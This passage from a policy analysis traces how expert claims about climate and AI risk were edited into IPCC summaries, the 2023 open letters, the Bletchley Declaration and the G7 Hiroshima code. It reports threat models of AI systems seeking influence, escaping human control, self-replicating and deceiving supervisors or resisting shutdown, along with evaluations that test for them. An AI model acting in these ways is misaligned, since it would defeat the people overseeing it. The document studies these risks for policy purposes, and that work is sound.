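Delegates also use the scales to bargain. During the 2021 approval session for the report on climate science, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to wording that was not calibrated, and often urged the panel to delete statements that the authors could not quantify or clarify. Germany, by contrast, asked why the draft called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference.

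### Which governments take which side

Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, measured how governments take sides in approval sessions. The study covers 574 statements from six summaries, one for each of the three working groups in both the 2013–14 and 2021–22 assessments. Hai matched the statements with reports in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent service that names the delegations that asked for or opposed a change.

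For each statement, Hai gave every pair of countries an agreement score of +100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact. In 2014, for example, India and Saudi Arabia wanted to change a sentence that New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland defended. India therefore scored +100 with Saudi Arabia and −100 with the United Kingdom. The 86 countries in the data form 3,655 pairs, and most pairs scored 0 on most statements, so the average was only 0.07. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, so their average was −1.4.

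Hai also placed each country on a single scale by the drafts it supported or opposed, and tested what predicted its place. Countries' voting positions in the UN General Assembly, a common measure of support for a US-led international order, explained 48% of the variation that total greenhouse gas emissions left unexplained. Emissions explained 13% of the variation that voting positions left unexplained. The United States and other countries that industrialised early were at one end of the scale, and emerging economies such as India at the other. The main dispute was therefore among large polluters, over how to share the burden of cutting emissions, rather than between large polluters and vulnerable countries such as Tuvalu.

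Hai expected this dispute to depend on how certain the science was. If a finding is uncertain, the United States and China can both gain from wording that stresses the doubt, because it weakens the case for emissions cuts either would have to make. If the finding is certain, they cannot plausibly add doubt, and they argue instead about which countries the sentence singles out. The data give some support to this. On the most certain statements, two countries one standard deviation apart in their UN voting had an agreement score about 0.24 lower than two countries that voted alike. On the least certain statements, the gap was about 0.15. For the countries furthest apart in UN voting, moving from the most certain to the least certain statement would raise the score by 0.37, or roughly two fewer disagreements in 574 statements.

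Hai calls this result suggestive. The idea that large polluters agree on uncertain science and quarrel over certain science is an interpretation, because the effect appeared among pairs of countries that vote differently at the UN, and differences in emissions had no detectable effect. The data include only recorded interventions by named countries. A small delegation that seldom speaks therefore looks moderate, whatever its government thinks, and Hai had to ignore countries that the Bulletin mentioned only as "and others". The scores record which side each country took, so they do not show whose wording ended up in the summary.

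### Three omissions

In April 2014, governments removed figures from the mitigation summary that showed greenhouse gas emissions by country income group. The 1992 climate convention had placed the heaviest duties on a fixed list of countries that were rich at the time. Grouping countries by current income would have drawn attention to rapidly growing emissions in countries outside that list, above all China, while governments were negotiating the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments also resisted a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Frustrated authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of one for them.

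The governments had plainly political motives but also a reasonable argument. Emissions can be grouped by income, region or historical responsibility. Each grouping makes different countries look responsible, and science does not determine which one to use. The figures remained in the longer report, which is public but which few people consult.

In 2022 governments disagreed about whether the mitigation summary should refer to phasing out fossil fuels. Hai quotes their written comments on the last draft. China proposed language agreed at the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, a "phase down of unabated coal power" and an end to inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase altogether. The approved summary uses the term "phase-out" once, for "emissions-intensive facilities". A footnote defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without measures that substantially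 reduce their emissions, such as capturing at least 90% of the carbon dioxide from a power plant.

The following year, in December 2023, the United Arab Emirates presided over the UN climate conference and claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels in order to limit warming to 1.5 °C. A spokesperson said that the country was simply "quoting the science". A reader who had seen only the IPCC summary would have found it hard to object, because fossil fuel producers had successfully lobbied to remove the relevant wording. A defender of the deletion could say that "phase-out" names a policy and that the IPCC is supposed to be neutral about policy.

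Governments had no part in the best-known omission in the 2007 report. Its authors projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, and said in a caveat that this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), the report's authors could instead have used the existing models and added warnings, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound.

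The IPCC authors could not agree on how much the ice would add to sea-level rise, so they assumed that it would keep flowing at about its current rate. The assessors of the ozone layer had made much the same choice when they left out chemical reactions that they could not calculate. Several of the IPCC authors later defended the assumption as the best judgement possible at the time, since they had no reliable model and the alternative methods had not yet been peer reviewed. But people quoted the range for sea-level rise without mentioning the assumption, and studies published soon afterwards gave estimates of up to two metres. A city would need different sea walls for a rise of two metres than for half a metre.

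### Caution and political weight

Brysse and colleagues see the sea-level range as an example of a general habit, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year. Summer ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated, and no IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

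One reason for the habit may be that scientists suffer more for overestimating a danger than for underestimating it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

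The evidence for excessive caution is strongest for ice and sea level, where the models left out something important. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at a small share of all climate projections, that temperatures had risen roughly as the later reports projected, and that the 1990 report had predicted too much warming. Some errors also overstated the danger. In 2010 the IPCC expressed regret over a paragraph in the 2007 impacts report that gave a poorly supported date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. In a review for Science Feedback, the climate researcher Alexis Berg rejected the broader claim that scientists had completely underestimated climate change, and said that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

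Defenders of government approval say it gives findings a weight that scientists alone could not. In 1995 the IPCC said the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By 2021 its authors wanted to call human influence on warming unequivocal, and Saudi Arabia objected. The authors and their co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, insisted that this was a statement of fact. Governments kept "unequivocal" and agreed to refer to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean and land" instead of the "climate system". Having approved the sentence, they can hardly dispute it at the next climate conference, and campaigners can cite it in court.

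Approving a summary does not bind governments to much else. When they approved one on 1.5 °C of warming in 2018, the United States declared that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report, and the conference instead welcomed its "timely completion". Approval seems to help most when a finding is so firm that the authors will not give way, and least when it identifies particular countries or fuels. Without governments in the process, the summaries might have kept the income figures and the fossil fuel wording, but the authors would still have left the ice out of the sea-level range.

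### What carries over to AI

China's proposal on coal is public because the IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them. Governments seldom publish the drafts of a declaration on AI, but a summit host could easily release the first draft and each government's comments after the meeting. Delegates might then make their real objections in private, which would leave the record incomplete, but outsiders could at least see which claims were missing from the final declaration.

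The likelihood scale would be harder to use for AI. On that scale, the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction through AI would be "exceptionally unlikely", the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be "very unlikely", and Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% would be "unlikely". These estimates do not all answer the same question, but negotiators would still have to choose between them or use the broadest term, "unlikely". The public also misreads these terms. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 41% will underrate a well-established finding about heatwaves described as "very likely", but will greatly overrate a 5% risk of AI catastrophe. Governments that use these terms for AI should print the numbers beside them.

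The confidence scale fits AI better, because experts can use it to report thin evidence and low agreement without giving a probability. For harder cases, the IPCC has the term "deep uncertainty". *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) quotes the IPCC's definition, under which deep uncertainty exists when experts or other interested parties do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. AI researchers disagree about all three. The paper recommends looking for policies that would work tolerably well across many plausible futures, and adjusting them as evidence arrives, instead of first seeking agreement on a forecast.

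Recording dissent would also help. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, sets out the argument that officially recording credible minority views can strengthen an assessment's authority by showing that the process was fair. A minister would learn more from a footnote giving Yann LeCun's reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction than from the phrase "some experts". But opponents of regulation might quote the footnote and ignore the text above it. For sea level, Hulme suggests that the IPCC authors could have collected experts' individual estimates and published the spread, which would suit AI for the same reason.

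The IPCC's timetable is too slow for governments to copy when they need forecasts about AI. Its three rounds of review take at least 22 weeks under the normal rules, not counting the time for writing. Line-by-line approval adds only a week or two, but it gives governments a way to delay the reports. Skea, who chairs the IPCC, reported in May 2025 that governments had failed at three plenary sessions to agree on a schedule for the next set of reports. The International AI Safety Report avoids delays over approval by leaving the final wording to its writers.

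If Hai's result applies to AI, the United States and China may find it easier to agree on vague statements about risk while the science is uncertain. Better evidence could then make them argue more, because a firm finding would raise the question of whose companies had to slow down. This is speculation from a small effect in another field. A more practical reason to hesitate before giving governments line-by-line control over an AI assessment is that they do not yet have treaty talks on AI in which to use the findings they edit. Climate negotiators meet every year under a treaty, and they do not have to argue about the science again once governments have approved a finding.

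## From open letters to the Bletchley Declaration, March to November 2023

Expert claims reached the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 informally, through two open letters, a meeting between the British prime minister and three company heads, and a draft by the British hosts. Delegates to the climate panel edit a summary that scientists have already written, but the governments at Bletchley Park had no such summary because nobody had yet assessed the research on frontier AI for them. Bloomberg's excerpts from the British draft, which it saw two weeks before the summit, show how some of the claims changed before governments agreed on the text.

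### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and official tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and 31,810 by a later count in the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, but no leading laboratory paused training.

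The letter's most alarming ideas took the form of questions. Should people let machines flood the public with propaganda, or automate every job? Should they develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? A person could sign because of any one of these concerns. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, and so did Gary Marcus, who has since argued that attention to the end of the world makes real harms worse. The first work in the letter's notes is the 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, although Bender and Gebru regard talk of machine takeover as a distraction. The letter's plainest factual claim was that laboratories were already racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

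The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, date, cause or remedy. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would show how many experts shared that concern.

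Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the one-sentence May statement on extinction, which required nothing of their companies. They were very unlikely to have signed the March pause letter. The statement described a more severe danger than the letter, which had not used the word "extinction", but it proposed no action. This change took place before diplomats had worked on either text.

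The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day as the statement, made a stronger claim than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the risks, while the signatories had compared only the priority they should receive. Someone could think extinction from AI far less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to give it equal priority, for example because hardly anyone was working on it. The release also acknowledged harms that AI was already causing, and noted that no leaders from Meta, where Yann LeCun then worked, had signed.

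### From the laboratories to Downing Street

Six days before that release, British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three laboratories. In their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a decade in which British legislators and regulators worried mainly about bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. In July 2022 the government was still asking regulators to focus on "high-risk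 concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Confidence in the government's light-touch approach weakened after ChatGPT came out that November.

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and in July Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. According to *On the UK Summit*, Matt Clifford of the prime minister's office shared the summit's objectives on 10 September. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action. Britain had therefore settled the framing before other governments saw any wording. They could argue about how to describe the risks of the most capable models, but they could no longer get a general declaration about AI in hiring, policing or welfare.

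The sequence of events suggests that the laboratories had some influence on the agenda, and Sunak more or less confirmed it in a speech on 26 October. He argued that "when so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). This shows that he took the warnings seriously, but not that the companies chose the agenda. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were pressing much the same concern from universities.

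### What the British paper said about disagreement

On the day of that speech, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. Officials had asked eight experts for comments, including Bengio, who fears an uncontrollable agent, and Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology. The paper is the fullest official account of expert disagreement from the months before Bletchley.

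The officials distinguished two ways in which people could lose control. In one, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. In the other, AI systems work to gain influence and reduce human control. A system would have to be disposed to do this, whether because of a malicious instruction or an unintended goal, and able to succeed against people trying to stop it. The officials judged that current systems lacked this ability, although they saw early signs of it in tests of manipulation and hacking.

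The officials reported disagreement on nearly every question. They wrote that some experts feared future systems would seek influence, "although this is contested". Many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, while many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Some thought that discussing it distracted from present harms. The officials added that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. Experts also disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger of biological weapons.

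In these passages, the officials wrote "some" and "many" for both sides, so a reader learns that experts disagree but gets almost no idea of how they divide. The officials also said that they had focused on evidence for risks. But anyone who read the paper would have seen loss of control described as a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong accused the government of making a "bold claim" that frontier AI might follow goals of its own and wipe out the human race. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, sells work on this problem. But the officials had attributed that fear to some experts and reported that others rejected it. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, raised a more basic objection in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called extrapolation a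 very inexact process whose results are often no better than random, and doubted that long-term speculation would achieve much.

The paper came too late to have much influence on the declaration. Officials had aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and the paper came out on the 26th.

### The draft and the final text

The draft was dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted about a dozen phrases from it in their Bloomberg article, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The National printed the same passages and credited Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm the wording. The table compares the main phrases with the agreed text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

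| Draft, 16 October | Final text, 1 November | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI "must be" safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" | Softening |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" them | Loss of ranking, softening |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Loss of mechanism |
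| Capabilities "not fully understood" | "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | Uncertainty added |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severity kept |
| Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from the "most significant capabilities" | Softening |
| Developers of "potentially dangerous" AI have a special responsibility | Developers of "potentially harmful" AI have it | Softening |
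| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Softening |

The governments kept the word "catastrophic", which Sunak had pushed for, in a sentence almost identical to the one that all five hypothetical experts in the first section could sign. They also kept the draft's phrase that the harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", so a government that worried about terrorists but thought rogue machines absurd could readily accept the sentence.

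The clause about systems seeking influence changed most. The British discussion paper used almost the same words, but it said that some experts feared future advanced systems would seek influence and that others contested this. The draft said that AI systems "may seek" it, without mentioning who thought so or who disagreed. The host had turned a disputed expert opinion into a claim for governments to state as their own. The governments could make the sentence accurate by restoring the words "some experts" and "contested" or by removing the mention of seeking influence, and they chose to remove it.

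The replacement is vague, but it includes "alignment", the research field's own term for making AI systems do what people intend, and Russell could find his argument about badly specified objectives in that term. The new wording is also broader, since it covers the gradual handover of decisions that the British paper described and the draft had left out. However, it does not indicate what to look for, so regulators could cite the declaration in support of different tests. A regulator who fears that a model may seek influence will test whether it deceives its supervisors or resists being switched off, while one who thinks of "issues of control" as product faults will test whether it works reliably.

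The declaration is more specific about misuse than about loss of control. The governments said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which Bloomberg had also found in the draft, so a reader can picture an attack on a hospital's computers or a new pathogen. The text gives no such example for loss of control. The declaration also dropped the draft's ranking of misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks, but that ranking covered only risks at the frontier of AI and did not compare the two with discrimination or unemployment.

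"Dangerous" occurs four times in Bloomberg's excerpts and nowhere in the declaration. Researchers who test models use "dangerous capabilities" as a technical term for abilities such as helping to build a weapon, so the edit removed some of their vocabulary as well as making the text less alarming. Replacing "dangerous" with "significant" can be defended because largely the same abilities make a model useful for legitimate chemistry and for making poisons. The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics is harder to defend on accuracy, because people can see whether a metric is clear, but each government decides for itself what is appropriate. The declaration uses "appropriate" nine times in about three pages.

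The added words "hard to predict" made the text more candid. Sunak's officials had used the same phrase about risks in their discussion paper, so they may have added it. But the governments were describing uncertainty about what AI systems can do, not disagreement among experts. A reader may conclude that experts are united in their concern and only lack data. The declaration does not indicate that many researchers thought loss of control very unlikely, although the British government had reported this six days earlier.

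Disagreement did appear in a less formal record of the summit. On 1 November ministers, company leaders and researchers met in eight roundtables, and the British hosts published the chairs' notes the same day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes a summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. The participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, and said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. They called this "an active discussion among AI researchers". They also raised the pause letter's central demand, saying that "potentially even a pause" in some frontier development might be suitable.

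Teo didn't need any government's approval for the notes, which is probably why they state the doubts more frankly and propose bolder remedies. They came out after governments had agreed the declaration, so they could not have affected it. Officials who speak for one country have a similar freedom. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the British security service, warned that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library records. The warning is close to the clause that the governments had dropped two years earlier.

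Journalists tend to quote the most striking lines of a leaked document, so the excerpts probably overstate how alarming the draft was and how consistently negotiators softened it. The excerpts also don't show what governments added. The declaration has a paragraph on human rights, bias and privacy, and a sentence on the needs of developing countries. These may have been in the draft from the start, or they may have been added to secure a government's agreement.

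### Who asked for the changes

Nobody has published the comments that governments sent on the draft, so who asked for what is mostly unknown. The best evidence concerns the European Commission. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and a text in line with the EU's AI legislation, including attention to cyberattacks and to loss of control over advanced systems. The Commission therefore seems unlikely to have pushed to remove references to loss of control, though it could still have preferred milder wording.

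China's position is known only in outline. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, called at the summit for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). The final text also uses "unintended" before "issues of control". This is weak evidence of Chinese drafting, since the word is common and the draft already mentioned "unintentional" harm. Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which the organisers did not announce at the time. Some Chinese academics at the summit wanted more than their government had signed. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, noted that several had backed a statement calling for stricter measures against an "existential risk to humanity".

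President Biden issued an executive order on AI in the week of the summit, and the American government used the summit to announce an AI safety institute to match Britain's. The G7, which includes the United States, had just published a code of conduct for AI developers. These actions don't show what American officials thought of the clause on AI seeking influence.

A few phrases in the final text echo the approaches of particular governments. The declaration asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and "pro-innovation" had been the British slogan for AI regulation since 2021, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The next sentence allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk", the method used in the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Endorsing both approaches left Britain and the EU free to carry on as before. Bloomberg did not quote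 either phrase from the draft, but they may have been there from the beginning.

### Too weak, or about the wrong risks

People who wanted strong action found little in the declaration. The pause letter had called for a halt, audits, liability and the tracking of computing power. The governments resolved to cooperate, support research and meet again in 2024, and they encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency". The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the outcome a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* pointed to Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed both open letters and chaired a roundtable. Zeng was still asking for a network of national safety institutes after governments had endorsed the declaration. They had promised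 to support a network for scientific research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration did not mention national institutes.

Defenders replied that critics were measuring the text against an agreement nobody could have reached. Meyer thought it natural for a first declaration to lack firm commitments when the parties were rivals with conflicting legal systems and few people had considered the subject a serious threat a year earlier. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argued that the word "summit" had raised false expectations, since Bletchley was closer to a conference than to an all-night negotiation, and that the alternative was no meeting at all. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that Sunak could point to aims he had achieved.

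The defenders could also point to what governments agreed outside the declaration. Britain and a group that Sunak called "like-minded governments" arranged with several AI companies to test new models before release (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). China was not in the group. Governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The declaration's vague text may have helped, because it let China sign while other governments went further among themselves. But those governments might have done the same without any declaration.

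Other critics thought the text gave the researchers' warning too much weight. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, welcomed China's signature but worried about the "continued emphasis on frontier models". She said in City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* that less fashionable AI systems had been in use for ten years and were "already doing real harms". Civil society groups issued a joint communiqué urging governments to regulate well-established harms first. Some of these groups also complained that the organisers had shut them out, while the heads of the laboratories attended. The Institute for Government thought it fair to ask whether Sunak had needed to give so much of the framing to Elon Musk, whom he interviewed after the summit on Musk's social network.

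The critics suspected that companies gain from a focus on future dangers, because rules for the most advanced models can burden smaller competitors and the focus draws attention away from what the companies' products already do. The British minister for AI told City A.M. that he would "absolutely hate to see" the big laboratories capture regulation. But the laboratories did not all want the same thing, and nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the extinction statement. The focus on future dangers also had strong support among academics with no company to protect.

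The UK government answered that other international forums were already dealing with the other risks of AI, so a summit on frontier models would fill a gap (*Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, 2023). It also gave one roundtable to effects on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford. Using the other side's strongest word, "existential", the notes from that session describe known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Meyer observed that the declaration also acknowledged such concerns, though only in general terms.

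The declaration covers present harms first. Governments list human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and more, call them all "critically important", and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them", but leave that work to existing efforts. The nearest thing to a plan is the agenda at the end, which is for "addressing frontier AI risk". The critics were therefore right that the new work was all about the frontier, though any who thought governments had ignored present harms were wrong.

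Whether this was out of proportion depends on the baseline. In the survey that Grace and colleagues had run a few weeks earlier, false information and misuse by dangerous groups both worried researchers more than an AI system with the wrong goals. By that standard, the declaration gave loss of control a prominent place, though it placed at least as much emphasis on misuse of frontier AI. But the governments had diluted the warning in the extinction statement. Both complaints can be correct, since one is about which risks the declaration emphasised and the other is about how strongly it was worded.

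### What ministers and journalists said governments had agreed

Sunak soon described the risks more strongly than the declaration had. He told the closing session that governments had analysed everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely", and had agreed the first international statement "about the nature of all those risks". The declaration's own phrase was "issues of control", which could mean much less. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". There was a consensus among the governments, in the sense that none of them objected, but not among the experts.

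Sunak had been more careful a week earlier, in his speech of 26 October. He read out the extinction statement, then told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and added that "some experts think it will never happen at all". The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), presented the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war as Sunak's own warning, without the doubts. It had the same flaw as the Center for AI Safety's headline in May, which also turned a statement about priorities into one about the size of the risk.

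Reuters's *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) described an agreement that aimed to boost cooperation on AI safety, while Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that countries including the United States and China had "all agreed that artificial intelligence poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The second description is largely a fair summary, since the declaration does refer to potential catastrophic harm, but it refers to harm from the most capable models rather than from artificial intelligence in general. The phrase "to humanity" does not appear in the declaration either, so the catastrophe could be a cyberattack that shuts down one country's hospitals. Silicon UK's headline called the text a "Declaration Of AI's Danger", although the governments had removed "dangerous" from every passage in which Bloomberg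 had found it.

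## The G7 code of conduct and the Seoul summit, October 2023 to May 2024

Two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for AI developers that was much more specific about what could go wrong. It included a request that companies look out for models "making copies of themselves". All seven G7 governments then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers only to "unintended issues of control". The most likely reason for the difference is that the two texts had different purposes. Governments used the declaration to describe the risks in their own name and the code to tell companies what to test for, using a list that leading companies had already accepted.

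### From company pledges to the G7 list

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary pledges to the US government, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The pledges appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "red-team" new models (attack them or try to draw out dangerous behaviour) and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. The Biden administration said in the same document that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

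The G7 had started its own discussions of generative AI, called the Hiroshima Process, in May under Japan's presidency. In a statement on 30 October (G7, 2023), its leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct based on them. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. The first includes a list of seven risks, five of which come from the White House pledges.

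| Risk in the G7 code | In the White House pledges? | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", such as easier access to weapons | Yes, except nuclear | Added nuclear risks and "non-state actors" |
| "Offensive cyber capabilities" | Yes, as "cyber capabilities" | Systems that "aid" hacking now "enable" it |
| Risks to health or safety, for example from systems that control physical equipment | Yes, for physical systems | Added health, safety and "critical infrastructure" |
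| Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Yes, for copying | Added "training other models" |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Yes | Added breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| "Threats to democratic values and human rights", including disinformation | No | New |
| A "chain reaction" that could affect "up to an entire city" | No | New |

Much of the copying is word for word, including the remark that hacking skills could have "useful defensive applications". The G7 also adopted passages on insider threats, prizes for people who report flaws, and labels for AI-generated content. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code builds on the White House pledges and extends them beyond the United States. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) thought the code stood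 out among statements of AI principles for specifying who should do what.

The item on self-copying originated with evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this. In July, seven companies promised to test future models for the ability, and in October the G7 asked all developers of advanced AI to do the same. Neither the companies' commitments nor the G7 code mentions the negative result.

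Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the list a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity in the way nuclear war does. That reading goes well beyond the code, because the largest harm on the list affects a city, a community or a whole field of activity, and a government can ask for a test without expecting the model to fail.

The G7 has not said which governments proposed the additions. Nuclear weapons, non-state actors and critical infrastructure are standard concerns of security ministries, and the G7 often describes itself as a group of democracies. The source of "training other models" is harder to identify. The phrase may refer to an AI system that builds its own successors, but read literally it covers routine work, because developers were already using the output of one model to train another.

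The G7 also softened the request. The companies had promised "significant attention" to the risks, while the G7 asked for attention "as appropriate" in an eight-page code that uses the word "appropriate" more than thirty times. But the code also covers the most advanced systems already in use, whereas the companies' pledges on particular models covered only those more powerful than any released at the time.

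The list soon became agreed language. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reproduces nearly all of it in recital 110, along with the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control". The recital creates no duty, but it helps officials and courts interpret the Act's binding articles on "systemic risk". It also repeats an error by the G7's drafters, who had dropped a comma from the American text and turned the "design, acquisition, or use" of weapons into "design acquisition, or use".

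### What companies report to the OECD

In the code, the G7 promised tools to monitor whether companies were following it. The next year it asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to design one. Companies voluntarily answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the replies. The scheme opened in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD lists the participants but does not endorse or certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

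The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, omits the most specific risks in the code. It includes questions about bias, disinformation, privacy and intellectual property, but none about self-replication, offensive hacking or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first question is how the company defines and classifies AI risks. Developers can describe tests for self-replication in their answers, but a developer that runs no such tests can answer every question without revealing that.

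Open questions suit a scheme that covers many kinds of company, since a firm that builds customer-service software has little to report about nuclear weapons. But they make the answers hard to compare. The OECD's analysis of the first reports found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks, as MLex reported in *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

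On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the reporting scheme, which covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and was mainly intended to attract smaller firms (OECD, 2026). More than fifty organisations promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had reported in the first round but were not on the launch list, though companies can submit reports at any time. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the reporting scheme is becoming a general register of good practice.

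### Three texts from Seoul

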